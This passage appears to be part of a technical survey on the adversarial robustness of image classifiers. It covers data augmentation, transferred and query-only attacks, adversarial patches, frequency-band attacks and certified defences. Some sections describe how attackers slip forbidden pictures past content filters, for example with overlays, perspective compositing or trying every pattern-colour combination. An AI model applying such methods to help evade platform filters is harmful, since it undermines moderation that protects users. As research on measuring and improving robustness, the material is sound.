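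Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that g labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas AutoAttack gives an upper bound.

Randomized smoothing needs a classifier that stays accurate under heavy noise, so developers add the same kind of noise to the training images. Training on noisy images barely helped Goodfellow and colleagues' network resist adversarial examples, but that network classified each test image only once, without added noise. In smoothing, the robustness guarantee comes from a vote over the classifier's predictions on noisy copies of the image, and training with noise only makes that vote more decisive.

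This noise has the same average strength at every frequency, while natural pictures have most of their energy at low frequencies, so the noise hides fine detail and leaves broad shapes visible. A network trained on such pictures will tend to rely on low frequencies. In *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021), Sun, Mehra and colleagues found that the guarantees of smoothed classifiers deteriorated on pictures with low-frequency corruptions, such as simulated weather.

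They proposed FourierMix to correct this. It alters the amplitudes and phases of training images so that they cover more of the frequency range, and adds a loss term that encourages consistent predictions on noisy versions of the augmented images. They report significantly better guarantees than with other augmentations on a range of corrupted test sets.

A certificate for a foggy picture covers only small L2 changes to that picture. It doesn't guarantee that the classifier will give the clear and foggy versions the same label. A stronger attack could lower the accuracy reported for APR and DAT, but it can't invalidate a certificate, because the proof holds for any f, whatever augmentation it was trained with. FourierMix can only change how often f recognises the noisy copies, and therefore how large the certified radius is.

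## Transferred, query-only, patch and visible attacks

Most of the attacks described so far use the network's own gradients and change the picture only slightly. Outside the laboratory, someone trying to get a forbidden picture past an online platform's filter rarely has the filter's weights, and can alter the picture heavily as long as people still recognise what it shows. Augmentation might help more against such attackers, either because they search less efficiently or because their changes look more like the augmentations used in training.

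### Examples made on another network

In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested whether augmentation protects a network against transferred examples. Their targets were VGG16 networks, an older convolutional type, trained on CIFAR-10. The researchers made PGD examples on a substitute ResNet-18 and counted an attack as successful if both networks classified the clean picture correctly and the attacked one wrongly. The table includes label smoothing, which softens the labels but doesn't change the pictures.

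| Training of the target | Success with an ordinary substitute | Success with a substitute trained like the target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Cutout | 76.3% | 79.1% |
| CutMix | 79.5% | 54.6% |
| Mixup | 69.3% | 54.4% |
| Label smoothing | 72.3% | 46.7% |
| Adversarial, L2 budget 0.05 | 22.5% | 69.6% |

The first row comes from a separate experiment with a budget of 8/255. The other rows probably used the same budget, because Zhang and colleagues' strongest substitute succeeded about equally often against the ordinary target at 8/255 (96.6%) and against the CutMix and Mixup targets (97.6% and 94.5%).

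None of the augmentations clearly protected the target. The examples fooled the CutMix network eight points more often than the ordinary one and the Mixup network two points less often, but the rate for the ordinary network varied by about 3.5 points between substitutes. Adversarial training with a tenth of the usual L2 budget protected the target far better, although its advantage almost disappeared when the attacker trained the substitute in the same way.

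On ImageNet, Jeong and colleagues found small gains for CutMix under transferred PGD, partly because of its higher clean accuracy. Dividing accuracy under attack by clean accuracy roughly removes that effect. By this measure, examples from another ResNet-50 fooled the ordinary network on about 47% of the pictures it had classified correctly and the CutMix network on 45%. Examples from a ResNet-152 fooled them on 40% and 35%, respectively. The two studies found effects in opposite directions, but CutMix did not stop more than a small share of transferred attacks in either.

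The gradients help to explain why CutMix can look much better when the attacker has the weights. Zhang and colleagues compared two networks' loss gradients, g₁ and g₂, on the same picture by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖·‖g₂‖)

A value of 1 means the gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. The ordinary substitute had a similarity of 0.141 with the ordinary target, 0.056 with the CutMix target, 0.038 with the Mixup target and 0.014 with the label-smoothing target. Training with mixed or softened labels had turned the targets' gradients away from those of the ordinary substitute, yet examples that followed the substitute's gradients still fooled these targets about 70% to 80% of the time. The training had therefore made the targets' gradients less useful for finding adversarial examples without removing the examples themselves.

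Neither study included AugMix. The nearest evidence comes from the single-wave attack, which also needs no gradients. AugMix helped against weak waves but hardly at all against waves twice as strong.

### Augmenting the attacker's network

CutMix greatly reduces transfer when the attacker uses it to train the substitute. Zhang and colleagues mainly studied this effect, which is not a defence because it depends on how the attacker trains the substitute. Against the ordinary VGG16 at 8/255, examples from an ordinary substitute succeeded 71.4% of the time. Success fell to 37.6% when the attacker applied CutMix to a tenth of the substitute's training pictures, and to 15.7% with nine tenths. With Mixup, the rates were 49.1% and 27.6%. Cutout made no difference with small squares but lowered success to 53.1% with large ones.

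Zhang and colleagues explain this by two properties of the substitute. Its gradient should be similar to the target's, so that both networks are vulnerable in the same direction. Its loss should also be smooth, meaning that the gradient changes little as the attack alters the picture, so the direction stays useful throughout. CutMix and Mixup reduced the gradient similarity to the ordinary target from 0.141 to about 0.035, and on CIFAR-10 they also mostly made the loss less smooth.

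The effect also appeared against three commercial image-recognition services. At 16/255, examples from an ordinary substitute succeeded 53.8% of the time against Baidu's service, compared with 35.0% for examples from a CutMix substitute. The corresponding rates were 52.2% and 29.2% against Alibaba's service, and 13.4% and 10.8% against Amazon's. An earlier study by Mao and colleagues found no strong link between augmentation and transfer to real services.

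This effect does not help a defender, because the attacker chooses how to train the substitute, but it can mislead a tester. Someone who attacked the CutMix target only with examples from a CutMix substitute would measure a success rate of 54.6% and might conclude that the target is resistant, even though examples from an ordinary substitute would have succeeded 79.5% of the time.

Attackers can also use mixing to make their examples transfer better. *Admix* (2021) describes an attack that mixes other pictures into the input while computing the gradients, without changing how the networks are trained. Its examples, made on one ImageNet network, fooled a second one 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.4% for the best earlier method of this kind. Against an adversarially trained network, the figures were 39.0% and 30.7%. Mixing can therefore strengthen an attack when applied to the picture under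 attack, although using it to train the substitute network can weaken the attack.

### Attackers who can only send queries

Square Attack queries the target model directly, so the attacker doesn't need a substitute model. Each of its random changes pushes the pixel values inside one square to the edge of the perturbation budget. Saha and Garain (2024), in *Region Mixup*, ran the attack on PreAct ResNet-18 networks that had no adversarial training, with 100 queries per image compared with 5,000 in AutoAttack.

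The paper's own method, Region Mixup, divides a picture into quarters and blends each one with the matching quarter of a different picture. For all three augmentations, the training data also included the unmixed pictures. The table gives accuracy under attack, averaged over three training runs.

| Test pictures | CutMix | Mixup | Region Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 31.8% | 52.2% | 51.4% |
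| CIFAR-100 | 10.5% | 20.0% | 18.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 17.0% | 24.8% | 25.0% |

All three networks were about 96% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 pictures. An attack with a hundred queries made the CutMix network wrong on two thirds of the pictures and the Mixup network wrong on almost half. More queries can only lower their accuracy further.

CutMix did much worse than Mixup against Square Attack on every dataset, although it had done better under FGSM in Yun and colleagues' ImageNet test. Square Attack resembles CutMix in replacing the values in one region at a time, but its squares contain only a faint change of colour. A network that can handle a piece of truck pasted over a frog has not necessarily learned to ignore them.

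Saha and Garain did not test an ordinarily trained network, so their results can't show whether Mixup helps or CutMix harms. They also don't state the perturbation budget. In Olivier and Raj's sparsity measurements, successful L-infinity perturbations were rarer with Mixup than with no augmentation, but more common with CutMix. An attacker who guesses should need more queries when successful perturbations are rarer. If the same order holds for queries, Mixup slows this kind of attacker down a little and CutMix does not. An experiment that included an ordinary network and raised the query limit in stages could show whether this is true.

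Saha and Garain also used FGSM, and left out PGD because its strength "diminishes the practical relevance of any observed performance enhancements". Under FGSM, Region Mixup scored 6.6 points higher than Mixup on CIFAR-10. This lead disappeared under Square Attack, which is consistent with gradient masking.

### Adversarial patches

An adversarial patch is a small, plainly visible area in which the attacker may choose any pixel values at all. A printed sticker on a road sign is the usual example. If M is a mask that is 0 inside the patch and 1 elsewhere, and p is the patch's content, the attacked picture is

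x′ = M ⊙ x + (1 − M) ⊙ p

This is the CutMix formula with p in place of the second training picture. The resemblance suggests that CutMix, Cutout and Random Erasing (which blanks out a rectangle of random size in half of the training pictures) should protect against patches. Naveed and colleagues explain that erasing parts of a picture forces a network to recognise an object from what remains visible. The labels in CutMix also train the network to give a patch covering 10% of the picture only 10% of the prediction.

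A patch hides part of the object and adds evidence for another class. Suppose a network divides a picture of a frog into 16 regions and adds up the evidence from each, and every region contributes 2 points to "frog". Erasing one region leaves 30 points for "frog" and none for any other class. Replacing it with a piece of an ordinary truck leaves 30 points for "frog" and adds 2 for "truck". But an attacker searches for the pattern that raises the "truck" score most. If a pattern in one region yields 40 points, the network classifies the picture as a truck, although the other 15 regions still show a frog. Training on erased regions includes no such patterns, and training on pasted regions includes only pieces of natural pictures. To block the attack, the network would have to limit how much any one region can contribute, and neither kind of training enforces such a limit.

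The available evidence on adversarial patches is indirect. Yun and colleagues showed that Cutout and CutMix help when part of a picture is blacked out, but a black square, unlike an adversarial patch, contains no misleading evidence. Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*, included adversarial patches among 22 ways of altering ImageNet pictures. Their program shrinks the picture and places one of three ready-made patches over its corners. They compared seven augmentations on these alterations, and their examples of the alterations that CutMix handled best do not include the patches.

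Even a good result there would only weakly support the intuition. Earlier researchers had made the three patches on other networks, so the attack is transferred, and patches in the corners hide less of the object than a patch in the centre would. A direct test would optimise a new patch against each augmented network and against an ordinary network, then compare the results.

### Visible obfuscations

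The other alterations in Stimberg and colleagues' benchmark imitate what people do with image-editing software to get pictures past content filters. Some were similar to tricks the researchers had seen used against Google's own filters. They set aside three as a final test, which no network may train on:

- ColorPatternOverlay turns the picture grey and lays a coloured, slightly transparent pattern over it.
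- LowContrastTriangles divides the picture into three areas and reduces the contrast in each by a different amount.
- PerspectiveComposition places the picture inside a photograph of something else, for example on the screen of a phone, and tilts it to fit.

They made the alterations strong by searching for the settings that most reduced the accuracy of one large network. They then looked at 50 examples of each alteration and weakened the settings if more than two were unrecognisable to a person. The task has only 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, because a person may not be able to tell one breed of dog from another under a heavy pattern. On the main score, a network gets credit for a picture only if it classifies all three altered versions correctly, which simulates an attacker who tries each in turn.

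Stimberg and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on unaltered pictures, each network with one of seven augmentations. All seven raised the main score, but only CutMix and Mixup raised accuracy on all three final alterations. Mixup gave by far the largest improvement overall. AugMix helped a great deal with LowContrastTriangles but not with PerspectiveComposition. Reduced contrast is one of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, for which Hendrycks and colleagues designed AugMix. However, AugMix combines copies of a single picture, so it never shows the network one picture inside another.

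The results on the 19 remaining alterations follow the same logic. Mixup improved accuracy significantly on 15 of them, and it worked best when the attacker laid icons, text or a second picture over the original. CutMix worked best when the attacker shrank the picture and set it on another photograph or on a blurred copy of itself. In both cases, the attack resembles what the augmentation does in training, since a semi-transparent overlay is a Mixup blend and a picture set inside a photograph is much like a CutMix picture.

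Small-budget attacks have no such counterpart in the training pictures. Blending a pixel of brightness 200 equally with an overlay of brightness 80 gives 140, a change of 60 steps, while an L-infinity attacker at 8/255 may change the pixel by only eight. The overlay needs the larger change because its maker chose it without using the network, just as Mixup chooses its second picture. The smaller change works because the attacker computed it from the network's weaknesses, and random mixing is very unlikely to produce the same pattern.

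Robustness to image alterations can conflict with robustness to small-budget attacks. Adversarial training at 4/255 lowered accuracy on the three final alterations, and training on the 19 others gave no protection against small-budget attacks. A filter operator worried about edited pictures therefore has a reason to use Mixup even though it fails against PGD.

Larger networks also did better than smaller ones of the same type, and several large networks trained without altered pictures beat a ResNet-200 trained on all 19 alterations. The best of the 38 pretrained networks, a vision transformer, classified about 62% of the pictures correctly in all three versions. After combining the predictions of several networks, Stimberg and colleagues concluded that a score above 80% is realistic.

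The benchmark probably underestimates a persistent attacker. Stimberg and colleagues excluded alterations that depend on the tested network's answers, to keep the test pictures the same for everyone, and their program draws the settings at random for each picture. ColorPatternOverlay, for instance, has nine patterns and nine colours, so an attacker who could query the filter could try every combination at a fixed transparency in at most 81 attempts, and would need only one to work.

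## Whether protection at some frequencies costs protection at others

Adversarial training protects networks against small perturbations, but it made them worse at recognising the heavily edited pictures in Stimberg and colleagues' benchmark. A similar trade-off can occur between frequencies. Training a network to ignore faint, fine-grained noise may leave it more sensitive to gradual changes in brightness across the picture. If this always happened, frequency augmentation could only move a network's weak point from one frequency band to another.

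### How to make and read a Fourier heat map

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, looked for this trade with Fourier heat maps, which show how often a network makes mistakes when every test picture carries one extra wave. For each pair of frequencies (i, j), they build a pattern U that contains a single wave and has an L2 length of 1. They then change each colour channel of a test picture X to

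X̃ = X + r·v·U(i, j)

where v sets the strength of the wave and r is +1 or −1 at random. The network's error on the changed pictures gives the colour of one cell in the map. Repeating the test for every pair of frequencies fills in the other cells.

The centre of the map represents zero frequency. On CIFAR-10 pictures, which are 32 pixels wide, the cell three to the right of the centre represents a wave that repeats three times across the picture. A cell at the edge represents stripes that alternate with every pixel. Blue cells mark low error, so a small blue disc in the middle means the network has low error on low-frequency waves but not on high-frequency ones.

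For CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues used waves with an L2 norm of 4. Such a wave peaks at about 45/255, more than five times the usual L-infinity budget, but it is the same for every image and is chosen without using gradients. A heat map therefore measures sensitivity to single waves, not robust accuracy.

### Better in noise, worse in fog

Yin and colleagues compared three Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10: one with ordinary training, one trained on images with independent Gaussian noise at every pixel, and one with adversarial training. The ordinary network was highly sensitive to perturbations at all but the lowest frequencies. The other two made far fewer errors at high frequencies, but their region of low error around the lowest frequencies was smaller. The ordinary network also did better on random noise filtered to contain only the lowest frequencies, with less than half the error rate of either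 of the others.

Common corruptions show the same pattern. Relative to a natural image, Gaussian noise is strong in the high band, while fog and reduced contrast mostly change the low band. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the five severities of each corruption. AutoAugment, which Li and Spratling also tested, combines rotations, colour changes and other operations in a mixture found by search.

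| Training | Shot noise | Impulse noise | Fog | Contrast | All corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68% | 54% | 90% | 82% | 77% |
| Gaussian noise | 92% | 83% | 72% | 57% | 83% |
| Adversarial | 83% | 69% | 73% | 77% | 81% |
| AutoAugment | 78% | 86% | 95% | 95% | 86% |

Training with Gaussian noise raised accuracy on shot noise by 24 points but lowered it in fog by 18. Adversarial training raised accuracy on shot noise by 15 points and lowered it in fog by 17.

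Whether adversarial training helped overall depends on how the results are averaged. The adversarially trained network's mean accuracy was four points higher than the ordinary network's, but its mean corruption error was also higher, at 108 compared with 100. Mean corruption error divides the error on each corruption by the ordinary network's error on the same corruption, then averages the ratios. In fog the error rose from 10% to 27%, and a ratio of 2.7 outweighs several moderate improvements.

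Yin and colleagues attribute the trade-off to a bias towards low frequencies, which both kinds of training produce. To test this, they trained a network with a filter that removed high frequencies from every picture. It did better than the ordinary network on noise and blur but worse on fog and contrast. Its average accuracy was 83%, the same as with Gaussian noise training, so discarding fine detail alone can produce the same pattern.

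### Why training on fog-like noise backfired

Yin and colleagues tried to protect a network against fog by adding low-frequency noise to its training pictures. They matched the strength of the noise at each frequency to that of fog. The training made the network more robust to single low-frequency waves but less accurate in real fog. Its accuracy was 90.90% in the lightest fog, compared with 96.06% for the ordinary network, and 46.26% in the heaviest fog, compared with 74.29%.

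They suggest that low frequencies are harder to ignore because natural pictures keep most of their information there. The noise also differed from fog in how its waves were arranged, which matching their average strengths doesn't change. In real fog, many waves line up to form smooth patches of haze, while in random noise they combine independently.

More varied training worked much better. Yin and colleagues removed AutoAugment's brightness and contrast operations to keep the test fair, but it still improved accuracy on every corruption except pixelation, where accuracy fell from 73% to 71%. It raised accuracy in both noise and fog, so improving one does not require giving up the other. Some trade-off remained, because the heat map showed frequencies at which the AutoAugment network did worse than the ordinary one. These comparisons cover corruptions and fixed waves, whereas an attacker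 can compute a new pattern for each picture.

### Band-limited attacks

A band-limited attack tests one frequency band against such an attacker. At each step of PGD, the program computes the loss gradient and transforms it into frequencies. It sets every coefficient outside the chosen band to zero, transforms the rest back into pixels, takes a step and projects the perturbation back into the budget:

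δ ← Π( δ + α · IDCT( M ⊙ DCT(∇L) ) )

The mask M is 1 for each permitted coefficient and 0 for the others, and IDCT is the inverse cosine transform. Under an L-infinity budget, the attacker usually takes the sign of the filtered gradient before the step.

The DCT of a 32 by 32 colour channel has 1,024 coefficients, with the lowest frequencies in one corner. An attack limited to the 8 by 8 block in that corner can change only 64 of them, or 6.25%, but it can use its whole L2 budget on those 64. If the loss gradient had equal energy in every coefficient, the block would hold 6.25% of the energy and therefore a quarter of the gradient's length, since length is the square root of energy. For small perturbations, the attack would then need four times the L2 budget of an unrestricted attack to raise the loss by the same amount. If it needs much less than that, the network is unusually sensitive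 to those low frequencies.

The L-infinity version does not stay exactly inside its frequency band, as Maiya and colleagues point out in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*. For example, the slowest cosine wave on a row of four pixels has values 0.92, 0.38, −0.38 and −0.92. Taking the signs gives 1, 1, −1 and −1, whose DCT is 0, 2.61, 0 and −1.08. About 15% of the energy has moved to the highest frequency. Filtering out that frequency gives 1.21, 0.50, −0.50 and −1.21, which exceeds a budget of 1. An L2 projection avoids the problem because it only scales the perturbation down.

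### Low-frequency attacks on defended ImageNet networks

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, asked why earlier low-frequency attacks had worked so well. Restricting an attack to any small set of frequencies shrinks the search space, which might itself make the search easier. They therefore compared masks that kept the same number of low, middle, high or randomly chosen DCT coefficients. With a 128 by 128 block on a 299 by 299 image, each mask kept about 18% of the coefficients.

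The main targets were an undefended ImageNet network, an adversarially trained one, and the four best defences from a 2017 competition. Each defence processed the picture before passing it to the adversarially trained network, for example by removing noise or resizing it at random. The attack was a version of PGD with momentum, which averages the gradient over several steps. It ran on 1,000 pictures, with a budget of 16/255 when any wrong label counted as success and 32/255 when the attacker had to produce a particular label.

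The low-frequency mask beat the other three in every setting, so its advantage came from the frequencies rather than from the smaller search space. With this mask, the attack was roughly as successful against the defended networks as against the undefended one. Adding the competition's winning defence to the adversarially trained network left the attack's success rate unchanged.

Low-frequency attacks did not always beat unrestricted ones. Against the undefended network, the restriction weakened the attack. It also gave no advantage against the adversarially trained network when the attacker had its weights, took ten steps and accepted any wrong label, because the unrestricted attack already succeeded consistently. That network was therefore far from robust at high frequencies too, and it seemed strong there partly because the attacks were short or transferred. The low-frequency changes were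 visible at 16/255, although people could still recognise the pictures.

On CIFAR-10, the restriction always weakened the attack. Sharma and colleagues attacked Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network with ten steps at 8/255.

| Low-frequency block | Share of coefficients | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 32 by 32 (unrestricted) | 100% | 54.6% |
| 16 by 16 | 25% | 46.4% |
| 8 by 8 | 6.25% | 37.0% |
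| 4 by 4 | 1.6% | 26.5% |

The network misclassified 12.9% of pictures without an attack. The unrestricted attack added 41.7 percentage points of error. The attack on the 8 by 8 block added 24.1, more than half as much, using one sixteenth of the coefficients. Low frequencies are clearly important to an attacker on CIFAR-10, though the best attack uses the other bands as well.

### Low-frequency attacks with few queries

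Restricting an attack to low frequencies helps the attacker most when they can only query the target model. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) modifies two such attacks in this way. The boundary attack uses only the predicted label. It starts from a picture that already has the wrong label, adds random noise, and moves a little closer to the original whenever the label stays wrong. The other attack, NES, estimates the gradient from the loss at random nearby points and uses it to push the picture towards a particular wrong label.

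The boundary attack and NES normally draw independent noise for each pixel. When Guo and colleagues drew low-frequency noise instead, the median number of queries for a successful attack on an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 4,020 to 1,128 for the boundary attack and from 22,389 to 12,444 for NES. They counted the boundary attack as successful once the perturbation's L2 norm was below 12.27, which is about the norm produced by changing every pixel value in an ImageNet image by 8/255.

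They also ran a white-box attack restricted to the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, or 1/64 of the coefficients, to see how much an attacker loses by giving up the rest. It still fooled the network on every picture, but the mean squared change to a pixel value rose from 0.0000278 to 0.0000694, a factor of 2.5. If the gradient had been equally strong at every frequency, the perturbation would have needed to be eight times as long and the mean squared change 64 times as large. The low band was therefore far more sensitive than average, but an attacker with the weights would still not choose to use it alone. This agrees with the weaker results that Sharma and colleagues found against their undefended network.

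Low-frequency noise also defeated two filters applied to the networks' inputs, JPEG compression and a reduction to three bits per colour value. The original boundary attack made no progress against either filter. The low-frequency version reduced the average perturbation to about the success threshold within 30,000 queries, without knowledge of the filter.

In *Guessing Smart*, Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) found a similar benefit using Perlin noise, a smooth random texture from computer graphics. On another undefended ImageNet network, it raised the share of targeted boundary attacks that succeeded within 15,000 queries from 33% to 57%.

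All these query and transfer results come from studies published in 2018 and 2019. The defended ImageNet networks were as vulnerable as undefended ones at low frequencies, but their adversarial training was weak by later standards, so this finding may not apply to newer defences.

### Where adversarial perturbations lie in the spectrum

JPEG compression and other filters that remove fine detail became popular defences because many researchers believed that adversarial perturbations were mainly high-frequency noise. Researchers disagree about this partly because "high-frequency" can mean different things. Yin and colleagues found that PGD perturbations for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network were spread about evenly over all frequencies. Such a perturbation is high-frequency only relative to a natural image, which has most of its energy at low frequencies.

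The comparison also depends on whether the plot shows ratios or absolute changes. Adding 1 to a low-frequency amplitude of 100 raises it by 1%, while adding 1 to a high-frequency amplitude of 0.5 triples it, so a plot of ratios will show the second change as much larger.

The type of picture also matters. Maiya and colleagues measured which DCT frequencies of a perturbation most affect a network's output. In ordinary networks, these were mostly high for CIFAR-10 but low to middle for ImageNet and its smaller version, Tiny ImageNet. The pattern held for another type of network, for L2 attacks and for shrunken ImageNet pictures. The last result weakens Sharma and colleagues' explanation that CIFAR-10 behaves differently because its pictures are small.

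Another experiment suggests that the datasets differ because networks rely more on low frequencies to classify some datasets than others, and an attacker has more reason to change the frequencies a network relies on. Maiya and colleagues randomly removed 90% of the coefficients in the lowest quarter of frequencies during training, then tested the networks on complete pictures. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on Tiny ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet.

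Two networks can be vulnerable at different frequencies even on the same images. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that perturbations were more concentrated at low frequencies for networks that drew more of their information from those frequencies. Chen and colleagues also found a difference between convolutional networks and vision transformers in their filtering tests.

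Chen and colleagues also swapped frequency bands between clean images and their adversarial versions. Swapping isolates the effect of a band better than filtering does, because the network still receives a complete image. The middle and high frequencies of the adversarial image caused most of the errors in an ordinary ResNet-18, while the low and middle frequencies caused most of them in an adversarially trained ResNet-18.

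Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, found the same shift in a small ResNet-20 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, where perturbations against the network lay mainly in the low frequencies. Keeping only the central 16 by 16 block of Fourier coefficients, a quarter of the total, raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 43.12% to 46.12% but lowered clean accuracy from 76.67% to 74.18%. A similar filter raised accuracy from 0% to about 40% on the ordinary convolutional networks that Chen and colleagues tested, so the adversarially trained network had much less high-frequency damage to remove.

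The result was different under the C&W attack, where removing just the outermost frequencies raised the ResNet-20's accuracy from 39.78% to 61.06%. The spectrum of a perturbation therefore depends partly on how the attacker makes it.

Huang and colleagues found that CutMix lowered their adversarially trained network's accuracy under PGD from 42.13% to 40.72%. They argue that this is because CutMix encourages a network to use high frequencies, while robustness depends on low ones. But CutMix helped Rebuffi and colleagues' networks, which were larger, used weight averaging and trained for much longer. Limited capacity and short training in Huang and colleagues' experiment already explain why the results differ, whereas the frequency argument would still need to account for it.

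### Colour attacks and small perturbations

Some attacks change an image's low frequencies by more than a small perturbation budget allows, for example by shifting the colours of the whole picture while leaving its shapes alone. Xie, He and Fang (2026), in *TaFD*, tried to protect CIFAR-100 networks against both these attacks and ordinary L-infinity perturbations, which have more of their energy at high frequencies.

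Training a network against both an L-infinity attack and a colour attack called ACE often protected it against only one of them. A network trained with a method called RAMP kept 25.5% accuracy under the L-infinity attack, as much as one trained against that attack alone, but 2.9% under ACE. A network trained with another method, MNG, kept 30.3% under ACE but 4.7% under the L-infinity attack.

TaFD gives the two tasks partly separate weights. A small classifier predicts which family of attack an image may contain, and the main network then uses a frequency mask and a set of convolution weights trained for that family. TaFD kept 37.4% accuracy under ACE and 13.6% under the L-infinity attack, a better balance than either earlier method. But 13.6% is barely half of what training for the L-infinity attack alone achieved, so separating the weights reduced the conflict but did not remove it.

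Xie and colleagues give a mathematical reason for the conflict. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, and let u be a direction in which the network must respond in order to do its task. The requirement is

g · u ≥ C

where C is the response it needs. An attacker with a small L2 budget ε can raise the loss by about ε·‖g‖, so a shorter gradient is safer. The shortest one that meets the requirement has length C/‖u‖. If the network must also ignore every change of colour, the gradient can use only the part of u that lies outside the colour directions. That part is shorter than u, so the gradient has to be longer.

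### When the trade is unavoidable

The same argument applies to frequency bands. Suppose u has length 4 in the low band and 3 in the high band, so its total length is 5. The shortest gradient that meets the requirement has length C/5, or 0.20C. Its low-frequency part has length 0.16C and its high-frequency part has length 0.12C.

A network that completely ignores a useful high band must meet the whole requirement with the low band, which takes a gradient of length C/4, or 0.25C. High-frequency attacks then have no effect, to this order of approximation, but a low-frequency attacker gets 56% more effect from the same budget, and an unrestricted attacker gets 25% more.

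Protecting a network at some frequencies must weaken it at others only if its gradient is already as short as possible, and ordinary networks are far from that point. In Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues' tests, attacks with an L2 budget of 0.1 fooled most networks on most CIFAR-10 pictures, whereas Olivier and Raj's adversarially trained network kept 67.3% accuracy at a budget of 0.5. An ordinary network therefore has room to become less sensitive in one frequency band without becoming more sensitive in another.

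Experiments with band-limited adversarial training support this. Maiya and colleagues divided the spectrum into four bands, trained a network on adversarial perturbations from each, and attacked every network in every band. Each network resisted attacks in its own band, including the one trained on the lowest band. Repeating the experiment with 64 networks per dataset, one for each frequency, gave the same result. Training on middle or high frequencies also protected against attacks at a fairly broad range of other frequencies, while training on low frequencies protected against a narrower range.

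These results show that low-frequency training can protect a network against low-frequency perturbations, so the failure in the fog experiment does not hold in general. Yin and colleagues trained on random noise and tested on fog, while Maiya and colleagues trained and tested on perturbations computed against the network. To protect low frequencies, the training perturbations have to resemble the ones the network will face.

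Maiya and colleagues also found that standard adversarial training on ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet improved robustness to single-frequency attacks across the whole spectrum. On CIFAR-10, it shifted the networks' greatest weakness from high-frequency to low-frequency attacks. This shift could occur even if robustness improved in both bands, as long as it improved more at high frequencies. The clear losses in Yin and colleagues' work were under fog, low contrast and strong fixed waves, all of which change pixels far more than the usual attack budgets allow.

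The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) cites several studies in which adversarial training left networks vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations. One possible reason is that unrestricted attacks on ordinary networks rarely produce such perturbations, so training rarely includes them. Sharma and colleagues raised this possibility for the ImageNet defences but could not tell whether it was the cause or whether low-frequency changes are inherently harder to resist.

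Adversarial training can work less well when its perturbations are weighted too heavily towards either low or high frequencies. Maiya and colleagues gave the low-frequency part of each perturbation a weight of λ and the high-frequency part a weight of 1 − λ. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose at first as λ increased, then fell steeply when the high frequencies had too little weight. On ImageNet, increasing λ raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy, until robust accuracy dropped sharply at λ = 0.9. Protecting the low band can therefore reduce accuracy on clean images even when it doesn't make another band easier to attack.

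The trade-off between protection at high and low frequencies comes mostly from narrow training. AutoAugment improved accuracy in both noise and fog, and adding waves to AugMix greatly reduced the damage from the worst single wave at any frequency. A network with no unnecessary sensitivity left could gain protection at some frequencies only by losing it at others, but these experiments don't show how close current networks are to that limit.

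## Why random changes in a frequency band do not stop an attack in the same band

An augmentation can cover a whole frequency band and still leave the network open to attacks inside it. Soklaski and colleagues added waves of every frequency to AugMix, but each band contains far more patterns than training can sample. A random pattern is rarely close to the one that lowers the network's score fastest, which an attacker can compute from the gradient.

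### How much weaker a random change is

Close to a picture x, the margin (the correct class's score minus the highest other score) is roughly linear:

margin(x + δ) ≈ margin(x) + g · δ

Here g is the gradient of the margin. If the change δ may use only a band with k independent coefficients, then only g_B, the part of g inside that band, has any effect. A change of length ε shifts the margin by

ε · ‖g_B‖ · cos θ

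where θ is the angle between δ and g_B. An attacker picks the direction with cos θ = −1, which lowers the margin by the full ε·‖g_B‖.

A random change raises the margin as often as it lowers it. To find the typical size of the shift, draw k axes at right angles to one another, with one of them along g_B. The squared cosines between δ and these axes add up to 1. Since δ is random, it favours none of the axes, so each squared cosine averages 1/k. The typical shift is therefore

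ε · ‖g_B‖ / √k

In a band with k = 300 dimensions, √k is about 17, so the worst change shifts the margin about 17 times as far as a typical random change of the same length. Only about six random changes in a million lower the margin by at least a quarter as much as the worst change, and fewer than one in a billion billion lower it by at least half as much. If training uses 50,000 pictures 100 times each, with a new random change every time, about 30 of the five million changes will reach a quarter of the worst case.

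These figures illustrate a linear classifier and were not measured on a real network. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a more general result. In a space of d dimensions, an attacker who can search only a random subspace of m dimensions typically needs a perturbation √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one in the full space. A single random direction inside a band is the case m = 1, with d equal to the number of dimensions in the band.

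Fawzi and colleagues checked the formula on four convolutional networks. When the attacker could use only 1% of the dimensions, the formula predicted perturbations ten times as long as the shortest ones possible without that limit, and the measured averages were between 10.4 and 11.0 times as long. The rule also seemed to hold roughly for a subspace that was not random. They built perturbations from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", which gave the attacker one dimension for every 228 in the picture. The resulting perturbation changed the label but was too faint to see.

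### Where the linear picture fails

The rule can fail when the boundary between the classes is curved. If the shortest attack in a band of 300 dimensions has length r, a random change must be about 17r long to have a similar effect, and most of that movement is along the boundary. Over that distance, a boundary with radius of curvature R bends by about 300r²/(2R). For the bend to stay below a tenth of r, R must be at least 1,500 times r. The condition in Fawzi and colleagues' proof contains the same number, multiplied by a further constant. Random changes do more damage than the linear formula predicts if the boundary bends towards the picture. They do less if it bends away, which widens the gap between random and chosen changes.

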